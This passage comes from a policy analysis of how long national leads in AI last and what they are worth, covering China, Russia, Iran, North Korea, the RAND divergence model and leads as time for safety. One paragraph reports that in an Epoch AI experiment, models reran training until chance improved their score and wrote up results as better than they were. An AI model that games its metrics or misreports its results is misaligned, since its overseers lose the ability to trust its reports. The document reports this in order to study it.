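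North Korea used this approach to build nuclear weapons, giving a poor country's best scientists one goal and protecting their funding for decades. AI is harder to develop this way. A bomb design from ten years ago still works, but AI methods change every few months, so a language model that old would be useless. Researchers keep up by learning from colleagues, papers and code on the open internet.

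Isolation slows the work at every stage. Researchers have few foreign colleagues to ask for help, and the closed national network produces little text for training. Good programmers also have to earn foreign currency, which leaves them less time for research that might not produce results for years. The government also has reason to be cautious about language models built abroad, because they can reveal a great deal about South Korea and the Kim family that North Koreans are not supposed to read. Letting a trusted hacking unit use such a model is much safer for the government than giving one to every factory and school.

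Help from friendly countries eases some of these problems. In October 2026, North Korea and Russia agreed to more exchanges in AI education (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). Russia can offer teachers and experience from the war in Ukraine, but it is short of chips itself. China could help North Korea far more, though their most recent public contact was modest. A North Korean film delegation visited a Chinese company that makes AI videos and expressed interest in working with it (Hou, 2026, *North Korean film delegation tours Chinese company known for AI videos, agents*).

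### Why a lead of several years does not remove the threat

North Korea's most dangerous weapons do not depend on frontier AI. President Trump said in August 2026 that it had 57 nuclear warheads. That month it fired about ten missiles in a single day, probably of a type that can carry them, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Its constitution commits it to continue developing nuclear weapons, and it appears to be dispersing them, which would make them harder to destroy. An American lead in language models does not eliminate these warheads, though a much more advanced AI might one day affect deterrence.

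North Korea's ordinary forces can use AI without a data centre, as Russia's drones already do. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August that North Korea had sent Russia a 400-person drone unit, whose operators could bring home experience of modern drone warfare. In October, North Korean state media announced a test of an AI-equipped torpedo but published no pictures (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*). Even if that claim is exaggerated, a small model for recognising targets is within the country's reach.

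Falling behind in AI hurts North Korea least in hacking. Its hackers stole more than ever in 2025, before they had models nearly as good as those they can download now. Companies in the leading countries can use even better models to find and fix their own security flaws, but many attacks begin by deceiving an employee. A small cryptocurrency firm may also take months to install a fix that a large bank installs in a day, and the hackers need only one such firm. They can also get each stronger open model almost for free.

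## When a lead grows by itself

Suppose AI becomes good enough to do most AI research, and a developer that reaches this threshold then progresses four times as fast as before. A follower reaches it seven months after the leader, which is how far Chinese models have trailed on average since 2023. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 28. Both then move at the new speed, so the gap between them stays at 28 months of progress at the old pace.

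The follower reaches each capability level seven months after the leader, both before and after the speed-up. Before it, the frontier advanced at its recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the lag equalled a gap of about eight points. Afterwards the gap is about 33 points, an increase that a government tracking only the lag in months would miss.

### Constant, rising and unequal speed-ups

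In this example, both sides get the same constant speed-up. The table shows where they would stand a year after the follower reaches the threshold under other assumptions about the speed-up.

| What happens after the threshold | Lag in calendar time | Distance, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 7 months | 7 |
| Both speed up fourfold | 7 months | 28 |
| Both speed up fourfold, and their speed then doubles every six months | 7 months | 172 |
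| The leader speeds up fourfold, the follower twofold | 13 months | 52 |

If the speed of progress keeps rising, the follower stays seven months behind the leader, but the distance between them grows to more than 14 years of progress at the old speed. This growth cannot continue forever. If software approaches some limit, the leader slows down first and the follower catches up.

The lag itself grows only if the two sides speed up by different amounts. That could happen if the speed-up depends on compute, because a follower with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. A follower moving at half the leader's speed falls another half month behind every month.

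Copying could reduce the distance. If it let the follower reach the threshold two months after the leader instead of seven, a fourfold speed-up would leave the follower behind by eight months of progress at the old pace, instead of 28.

### Estimates of the speed-up

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI able to do all AI research could set off a runaway acceleration without new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again, but good ideas also become harder to find. Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and more time if it less than doubles efficiency.

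Eth and Davidson thought the evidence allowed for the faster case. They considered two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the large amount of compute that many experiments need. They answered that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. They estimated that automation might make software progress three to six times as fast. Software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and would then double every one or two months.

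Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. If the progress were spread evenly over the year, a seven-month lead would be worth at least 21 months of progress at the old pace in the first case and at least 70 months in the second.

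These figures are informed guesses. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that they rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but very uncertain. The importance of compute is also unsettled. According to gentic.news, Anthropic expects compute to determine how fast progress goes if AI ever builds its own successors without people. If so, the unequal case in the table would be the most realistic one for China.

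### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic relied on its own product for the ratings behind these figures. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

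If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A fourfold speed-up would require AI to take over tasks that fill three quarters of the time, even if it did them instantly. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Yet when Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Progress evidently grows less than the amount of code written.

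OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. Some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 of compute a day on coding agents, more than a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns in a month. A developer short of chips could not give many of its staff that much compute.

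Models have done much worse on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

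Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still did not match it. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. An AI that cannot reliably reproduce a published method also can't yet do much of a follower's copying.

In another experiment, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were poor at abandoning bad approaches.

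Anthropic's 26% figure is compatible with these failures because Claude can lead many separate tasks inside a project that people have chosen and keep correcting, while in the tests AI also had to do the choosing and correcting. The tested models were also from mid-2026, and progress has been fast. But the leader's current gain from AI is still below the fourfold threshold in the example, and is probably less than twofold.

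### RAND's model of two economies

Even if research never becomes fully automatic, a lead might grow through the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower that both have AGI. The title is RAND's term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model follows three gaps: technology (x), the use of AI in the economy, or deployment (z), and hardware (h). Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Three equations give the yearly change in each:

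dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β · min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + λ₂z + ρx − τ · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λ₃h + μy

The first terms, φ, ξ and ψ, represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a set number of months and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, imitation and competition shrink the gap, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. If λ is positive, the gap grows by itself.

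The other terms connect the gaps:

- Using AI produces experience that improves it, with strength β. Only AI that has chips to run on counts, so the equation takes the smaller of z and h.
- Better AI spreads further through the economy, with strength ρ.
- Deployment slows when it outgrows the hardware, with strength τ.
- A richer economy buys more chips, with strength μ. The income gap, y, combines the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories.

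RAND runs the model with fast capital, where investment follows productivity almost at once, and with slow capital, where it takes years.

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either shrink to zero or keep growing. They can grow in three ways.

**Self-improving technology.** If λ₁ is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research more than imitation helps the follower. Within RAND's ranges for the other terms, a positive λ₁ alone guarantees that the gap keeps growing.

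**Learning from deployment.** When chips are plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps grow if βρ > λ₁λ₂. Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at a rate of 0.15 a year, so that λ₁λ₂ is 0.0225. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps grow. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the gaps close.

**Turning income into hardware.** When chips are scarce, the loop sustains itself if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If λ₁ = −0.15, λ₃ = −0.2 and β = 0.5, μ must exceed about 0.046, which RAND equates with putting roughly 4.6% of GDP into AI hardware every year. Four American companies planned to invest $635–665 billion in 2026, about 2% of American GDP, so at these values the loop would not yet sustain itself. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI.

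### Results for leads of 3 to 24 months

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn strengths for these terms and counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two start equally rich, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
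|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining simulations, the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Most of these gaps were small, with the leader on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

The gaps close in about 20% of simulations however long the head start is, because the conditions for divergence depend on the strength of the feedback, not on the size of the lead. A longer head start only means that a growing gap starts out larger. Making the head start eight times as long adds 16 to 20 percentage points to the share of extreme outcomes. Smaller differences in the table, such as 44.8% versus 45.6%, could be chance, since each percentage comes from 500 simulations.

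RAND's months are the time during which the leader has an outside advantage, not the calendar lags measured for Chinese models. The strength of that advantage varies between simulations. At medium strength and without the feedback, three months would make the leader's technology about 13% better. At full strength, 24 months would make it about seven times better. So the table isn't a forecast for a China that is three or six months behind.

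Self-improving technology took a median of about ten years to produce a 100-fold gap, and the other two routes took about 14.5 years. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest measures, which slowed both the leader's research and its hardware growth, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving technology, but in only 12% of cases with it.

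### Why the frequencies reflect the assumptions

RAND sampled λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. When λ₁ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, even without any other feedback. This happens in five eighths of the simulations, and all of those diverge. They account for 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes, or 96%. Turning income into hardware produced another 80, and learning from deployment produced two.

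These results depend heavily on the starting belief about whether technology gaps reinforce themselves (a positive λ₁). About 78% of the simulations with a positive λ₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% of the others. Someone who thought there was only a one-in-five chance that gaps reinforce themselves would expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time rather than 51%, and would expect the gaps to close about 45% of the time rather than 21%.

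The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates. RAND assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after imitation. It also assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower automated its own seven months later, as in the opening example, the leader's advantage would grow for only seven months.

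The calculation also gives the leader a fixed advantage in speed, which would add the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year. In RAND's equation, λ₁ multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. If the leader's technology starts 28% better and the other terms are left out, a fixed advantage of 0.5 a year would make it about 190 times better after ten years, while a λ₁ of 0.5 would make it about eight quadrillion times better. No real economy could follow that path for long. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would end up very large but finite.

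The model also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work and that it always does what its owner wants. If people remain necessary for some tasks, adding more AI raises output less, and a lead in AI takes longer to become a lead in income, though the lead can still grow. If a leader lost control of its systems while hurrying to build better ones, it would not gain the advantage the model predicts and might be worse off than the follower.

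The model is most useful for showing which feedback would have to be strong for a lead to last. Its percentages are weak evidence of how likely that is.

### The case for diffusion

Past cases suggest that followers can narrow a lead. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma notes that Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery despite trying to protect it, and that American dominance in semiconductors eroded too. Rivals copied what worked, while the leaders found each further improvement harder to make.

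AI has so far followed this pattern. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. In October 2026, the best open-weight model did about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also caught up with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the ECI, though both were behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If better AI were already speeding up AI research a lot, one of these companies should be pulling away from the others, and none clearly is.

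The diffusion of AI models and methods might not stop a lead from growing. They spread much more easily than chips and data centres, so countries could draw level in what their best models can do and still grow apart in how much AI they can run. Diffusion would also have to speed up along with research. If research became four times faster and a method still took seven months to copy, that delay would equal 28 months of research at today's pace.

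The third is secrecy. British machines worked in factories whose workers could describe them or be hired away. A company could keep its automated researchers inside its own data centres and sell only weaker models, so rivals could not distil the researchers themselves. If AI did most of the work, fewer employees would know the methods and be able to take them elsewhere. But a rival that stole the automated researcher would get both the product and the means of improving it.

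Diffusion therefore looks like the better guide as long as people direct the research and companies sell their best models. It becomes less reliable once either changes.

### What China could run

| State | Automated research | Learning from deployment | Turning income into hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, probably months later and with less compute | Yes, especially in industry | Weak until it can make many more advanced chips |
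| Russia | Only on a small scale | In narrow fields such as drones | Very weak |
| Iran | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Very weak |
| North Korea | Hardly at all | In hacking | Only through theft and smuggling |

China has the researchers to automate its own research, and its models are nearly good enough, so it would probably reach the threshold some months after the leader. It would then have far fewer chips than the leader, which would reduce its speed-up by an unknown amount. If China sped up only half as much as the leader, a seven-month lag would grow to 13 months after one year and 19 after two.

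Chinese developers also use American models today to help develop their own AI. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to help build its training software. If American companies kept their best research models private, Chinese developers would lose that help just when it had become most valuable.

China is better placed to learn from deployment, because its AI Plus initiative promotes AI across the economy and it installs far more industrial robots than the United States. RAND's simulations do not include a follower that starts ahead in deployment. In the equations, such a follower would steadily reduce the leader's advantage in technology if it had the chips to run its deployment. Small models for factories need few chips, so China's chip shortage would hold them back less than it holds back chatbots or coding agents. But factory data would mainly improve robots and industrial software, so China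 could gain a self-reinforcing lead there and still fall further behind in general models.

Sytsma's essay suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure could also give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models. That may be true of power stations and buildings, but export controls and Huawei's limited output make it hard for China to turn money into computing power, so in RAND's terms μ is low however much Beijing spends. μ could rise around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

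The United States can run all three loops, but there is little sign yet that its hardware lead is growing by itself. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute gap with China grows by 2030 only if American controls are strict and Chinese production is weak, so policy would drive that growth at least as much as economic feedback.

### What the weaker states could run

One attempt in Epoch AI's experiment used 3,000 GPU-hours, which gives a sense of how much computing automated research would need. If those were hours on H100s, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could run almost 12,000 attempts a day and Huawei's Horinger site about 650. Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs could run 72, a thousand H100s in Iran eight, and a hundred in North Korea fewer than one. These figures leave out the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves, and larger experiments would be beyond the smaller clusters altogether.

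Russia could therefore automate some research, but it would test far fewer ideas than China or the United States. If it built its own automated researcher 20 months after the leader, and automation had made the leader's research four times faster, Russia would be 80 months behind at the old pace of progress. Russia does learn from deployment in one field, where its engineers use reports from the front to improve drones, but this doesn't help it train language models. It also can't easily turn its gains into chips while it is under sanctions.

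Iran has the same problem with chips, less money, and business owners with little reason to reinvest.

North Korea has a small feedback loop of its own. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, which can pay for smuggled GPUs and model subscriptions that help them steal more. The loop can improve its hacking for years, but it stops well short of producing a frontier cluster, which is too large to smuggle. North Korea also learns little from using AI at home, where few people can use it.

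If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that could do AI research, all three could still have it within days instead of years, though with few chips to run it on. They would then depend more than ever on the next release, because with the frontier moving four times as fast, each month without a new model would put them as far behind as four months did at the old pace.

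## What a leader can do with months and with years

A country that is ahead in AI gains only from what it does with its lead time, and it must finish some jobs before its rival catches up. For example, if it wants to repair its software before an enemy has a model that can break into that software, and the repair takes eight months, a six-month lead is too short.

Other jobs take both sides equally long. Suppose a better model lets the leader design a new missile, and either side needs five years to turn such a design into a weapon. If the leader is seven months ahead, it will have the missile in five years and its rival will have one seven months later, so the lead stays the same length. During those seven months, the leader will have only the first small batches.

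### How long each use takes

| Use | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a security fix | In May 2017 the WannaCry worm hit computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft published in March | Over two months for many owners |
| Enlarging a factory | CXMT's planned increase in wafers for high-bandwidth memory, from 30,000 to 100,000 a month | 2 years |
| Building a chip factory | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, from announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024 | Over 4 years |
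| Changing military doctrine | The US Army's rethinking after Vietnam, from 1973 to the AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 | 9 years |
| Fielding a new weapon | The F-35 fighter, from the main contract in 2001 to the first combat-ready squadron in 2015 | 14 years |

These are single cases, and a government in a hurry can go faster. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years. AI could shorten the design work in each case, but it would still take time for concrete to set and pilots to train.

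A lead of months is most useful where the hardware already exists and only the software has to change. In that time, a military can give its analysts a better model, break into a foreign network, or update the target recognition in drones it already owns. With a lead of years, it could also build new weapons in large numbers and learn to fight with them before its rival had any.

### Mythos Preview: a head start of months

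Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the clearest case so far of a company deliberately using a lead of months. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared such a model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first. Its *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

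How long the head start lasted depends on who was catching up, and in what.

| Date | Months after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 3 | Anthropic puts Fable 5, about as capable in general, on public sale with strong safeguards against hacking |
| July 2026 | 3 to 4 | Kimi K3, the best Chinese open model, fails to take full control of a machine in any of 41 browser tests |
| October 2026 | 6 | The best open model matches closed models from six to seven months earlier at hacking |
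| Late December 2026 to mid-June 2027 | 9 to 14 | Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's general level, if earlier trends hold |

The October comparison goes back to March or April, so it is unclear whether open models had matched Mythos Preview or only the weaker models just before it. The defenders' head start over anyone who could download a model was therefore at least six months, and perhaps closer to a year. It could have been six weeks longer if the partners had received the model when Anthropic's staff did.

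Whether six months is enough depends less on finding flaws than on writing and testing fixes and getting millions of owners to install them. Suppose a fix comes out one month after a flaw is discovered, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it in each month after that. Three months after the discovery, 25% of the machines are still open to attack. This falls to 3% after six months and 0.4% after nine. For software on a billion devices, 3% is 30 million machines. Some industrial equipment never gets fixes, and publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

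OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls such a period a "defenders window". OpenAI expects the window to close as open models approach today's frontier. But each new frontier model that finds deeper flaws opens another, so defenders need early access to each such model.

A government could also use the same months to attack, by keeping the flaws secret and using them to break into a rival's networks. That would leave its own companies exposed to anyone else who found the flaws. If it reports the flaws instead, the fixes also protect its rivals, because computers in Russia, Iran and China run much of the same software. Mythos Preview made systems safer for the United States and its companies, and probably for some US rivals too.

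### The argument from the Gulf War

The strongest claims are about leads of a year or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders, but the coalition had no such advantage over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights.

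The next step of the argument is that AI would shorten the time needed to gain such a lead. Billions of automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead would equal only about six years, and matching a 20-year lead would require a speed-up of about 34 times. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could still be enough if AI improved very rapidly, because the leader might have superhuman AI hackers while its rival's were only about as good as humans.

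The argument is weakest on how designs would become weapons. The 1991 coalition had spent years building its aircraft and training their crews, whereas automated scientists would give their owner only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build factories that build more robots, but the leader would first have to make those robots in ordinary factories. Even the 1991 victory had limited political results. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, and after the second war removed him, the United States could not control Iraq despite the same technological superiority.

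### Dominance under gradual progress

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader could become dominant without a sudden jump in AI. He assumed only that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

Kokotajlo compared countries using a scale like chess ratings, where a side with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He estimated that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. He concluded that since industrialisation, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

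No country ever got 30 years ahead, because ideas leaked, as Britain's did. But one company has fewer secrets to guard than a whole economy, and needs to guard them for only a few years. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten a month, the leader is three months ahead. If public research then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival needs only nine days to find those 30 ideas. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

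If each side relies entirely on its own discoveries, the lead in months holds steady, as in the earlier examples of automated research. Kokotajlo compares the two sides to cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If 90% of the acceleration came from a wind blowing on both cars, which represents published research, the gap in seconds would shrink quickly. This argument and the earlier one about leads that grow by themselves therefore both depend on how much of its progress the leader makes alone and keeps secret.

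Kokotajlo still holds that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose view of the future Kokotajlo had been disputing, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying and political campaigns run with better AI.

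### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States once had a four-year lead in atomic weapons. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Kokotajlo cites the case as evidence that secrets can hold for a while, since the Soviet Union needed those four years even with spies inside the American project.

Those four years did not give the United States dominance. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, and the United States supplied the city by air instead of threatening to use the bomb. It had only about 50 bombs, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another world war.

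Aschenbrenner wants the leader, once it has clearly won, to offer its rivals shared benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. He says that such a deal worked for nuclear weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, long after the American monopoly had ended, when five countries already had the bomb. The offer that the United States made while it alone had the bomb failed because the Soviet Union expected to catch up.

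The comparison has limits because AI, unlike a bomb, helps to build better versions of itself. A leader that starts four years ahead in AI might widen its lead over those four years. The monopoly still shows that a powerful invention is of little use until its owner has enough of it, and that a rival may refuse to give in even when it is behind.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit on any lead

China, Russia and North Korea already have nuclear weapons, so a leader would need a way to stop those weapons to dominate any of them completely. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide one. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

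Disarming a nuclear state is difficult because the attack has to succeed against almost every warhead. Suppose it has the same independent chance of destroying or disabling each one. North Korea has 57 warheads, by President Trump's count, and China has roughly 600.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 57 | Chance of stopping all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | practically 0% |
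| 99% | 56% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 55% |

Even a 99.9% success rate against each warhead would leave the attacker with almost an even chance that at least one Chinese warhead got through. This calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which may overstate the defender's chances, because one discovery could reveal every submarine at once. But the attacker could not rehearse, so it would have to risk its cities on an AI's judgement that an untried plan would work.

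A lead of months is too short to build the sensors, drones and interceptors that such a plan needs. A lead of several years might be enough if AI sped up both design and production, but the rival could spend those years making its forces harder to find. So a lead of years in AI is not enough by itself to give the leader dominance over a nuclear power.

### AI in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what a country with a long lead could do with the AI of early 2026. Iran has no nuclear weapons and has never trained a large model from scratch. American forces had Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets.

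Maven helped with strikes on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

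Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

AI evidently let American forces choose and strike targets much faster. It could not make old intelligence current, and a faster process leaves people less time to notice a mistake. The war's political results remain disputed, and Iran is already rebuilding the AI infrastructure that the strikes damaged. The war is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, whose claim concerns far more capable AI, but it is stronger evidence about the kind of lead that exists today. Much of the American advantage also came from aircraft and missiles older than any language model, so the war cannot show how much the AI lead contributed.

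### A lead as time for safety

A leader can also use its lead to make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner suggests, for example, a six-month delay at a critical moment, which a country two years ahead could take without losing its lead, unlike one only two months ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled this trade-off mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a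 rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

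*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ, and on how much the second team minds losing, *e*. The leader can be as safe as Δ / *e* without losing the race, and completely safe if Δ is larger than *e*.

The model has no unit of time, but adding one is easy. A team that drops all precautions raises its score by 1. If dropping them would save the team a year, Δ is the lead in months divided by 12.

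| Lead over the nearest rival | Chance of disaster at *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 83% |
| 5 months | 58% | 17% |
| 7 months | 42% | 0% |
| 12 months or more | 0% | 0% |

The one-year figure is invented, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real risk. If full precautions took only two months, a five-month lead would be enough for complete safety even at *e* = 1.

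In most versions of the model, more teams and better information both make the race more dangerous. When *e* = 1, the greatest possible difference in capability is worth as much as skipping all precautions. With two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It is 67% if each team knows both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

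Armstrong and colleagues needed strong assumptions to get these results. In their model, there is only one race, only the winner matters, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Capabilities never change, so no team can copy a rival or catch up during the race. The teams also cannot make agreements, although the paper recommends that they should. In reality, a leader may not believe that its AI is dangerous, in which case a longer lead adds no safety.

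*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated race between two players, in which unsafe moves speed up a player's progress but add to that player's risk. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe moves. If countries behave the same way, a long American lead could make the United States more careful and China less so.

### What a pause costs against each rival

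Suppose the leader stopped improving its models for six months while everyone else carried on as before.

| Rival | Lag in building before the pause | Lag after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 to 7 months | Between 1 month behind and 1 month ahead |
| Russia | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Iran | More than 2.5 years | More than 2 years |
| North Korea | 3 to 6 years | 2.5 to 5.5 years |

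The pause could erase the leader's whole lead over China, but it makes no meaningful difference against North Korea, because a country that can't train a frontier model in 2.5 years is no more of a competitor than one that can't in three.

The table uses backward-looking gaps, which may overstate how much of the lead a pause would use up. The forward-looking gap matters more during a pause, because the leader's level stays fixed. Estimates of that gap for Mythos Preview ran from nine to 14 months, so a six-month pause then would have left the United States three to eight months ahead. A pause could also slow China, because its developers would have no newer American models to copy from.

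North Korea's lag in using AI could shrink to almost nothing, because its hackers can download any Chinese open model that catches up during the pause. How much a pause helps any rival that relies on such models depends mainly on what Chinese companies publish.

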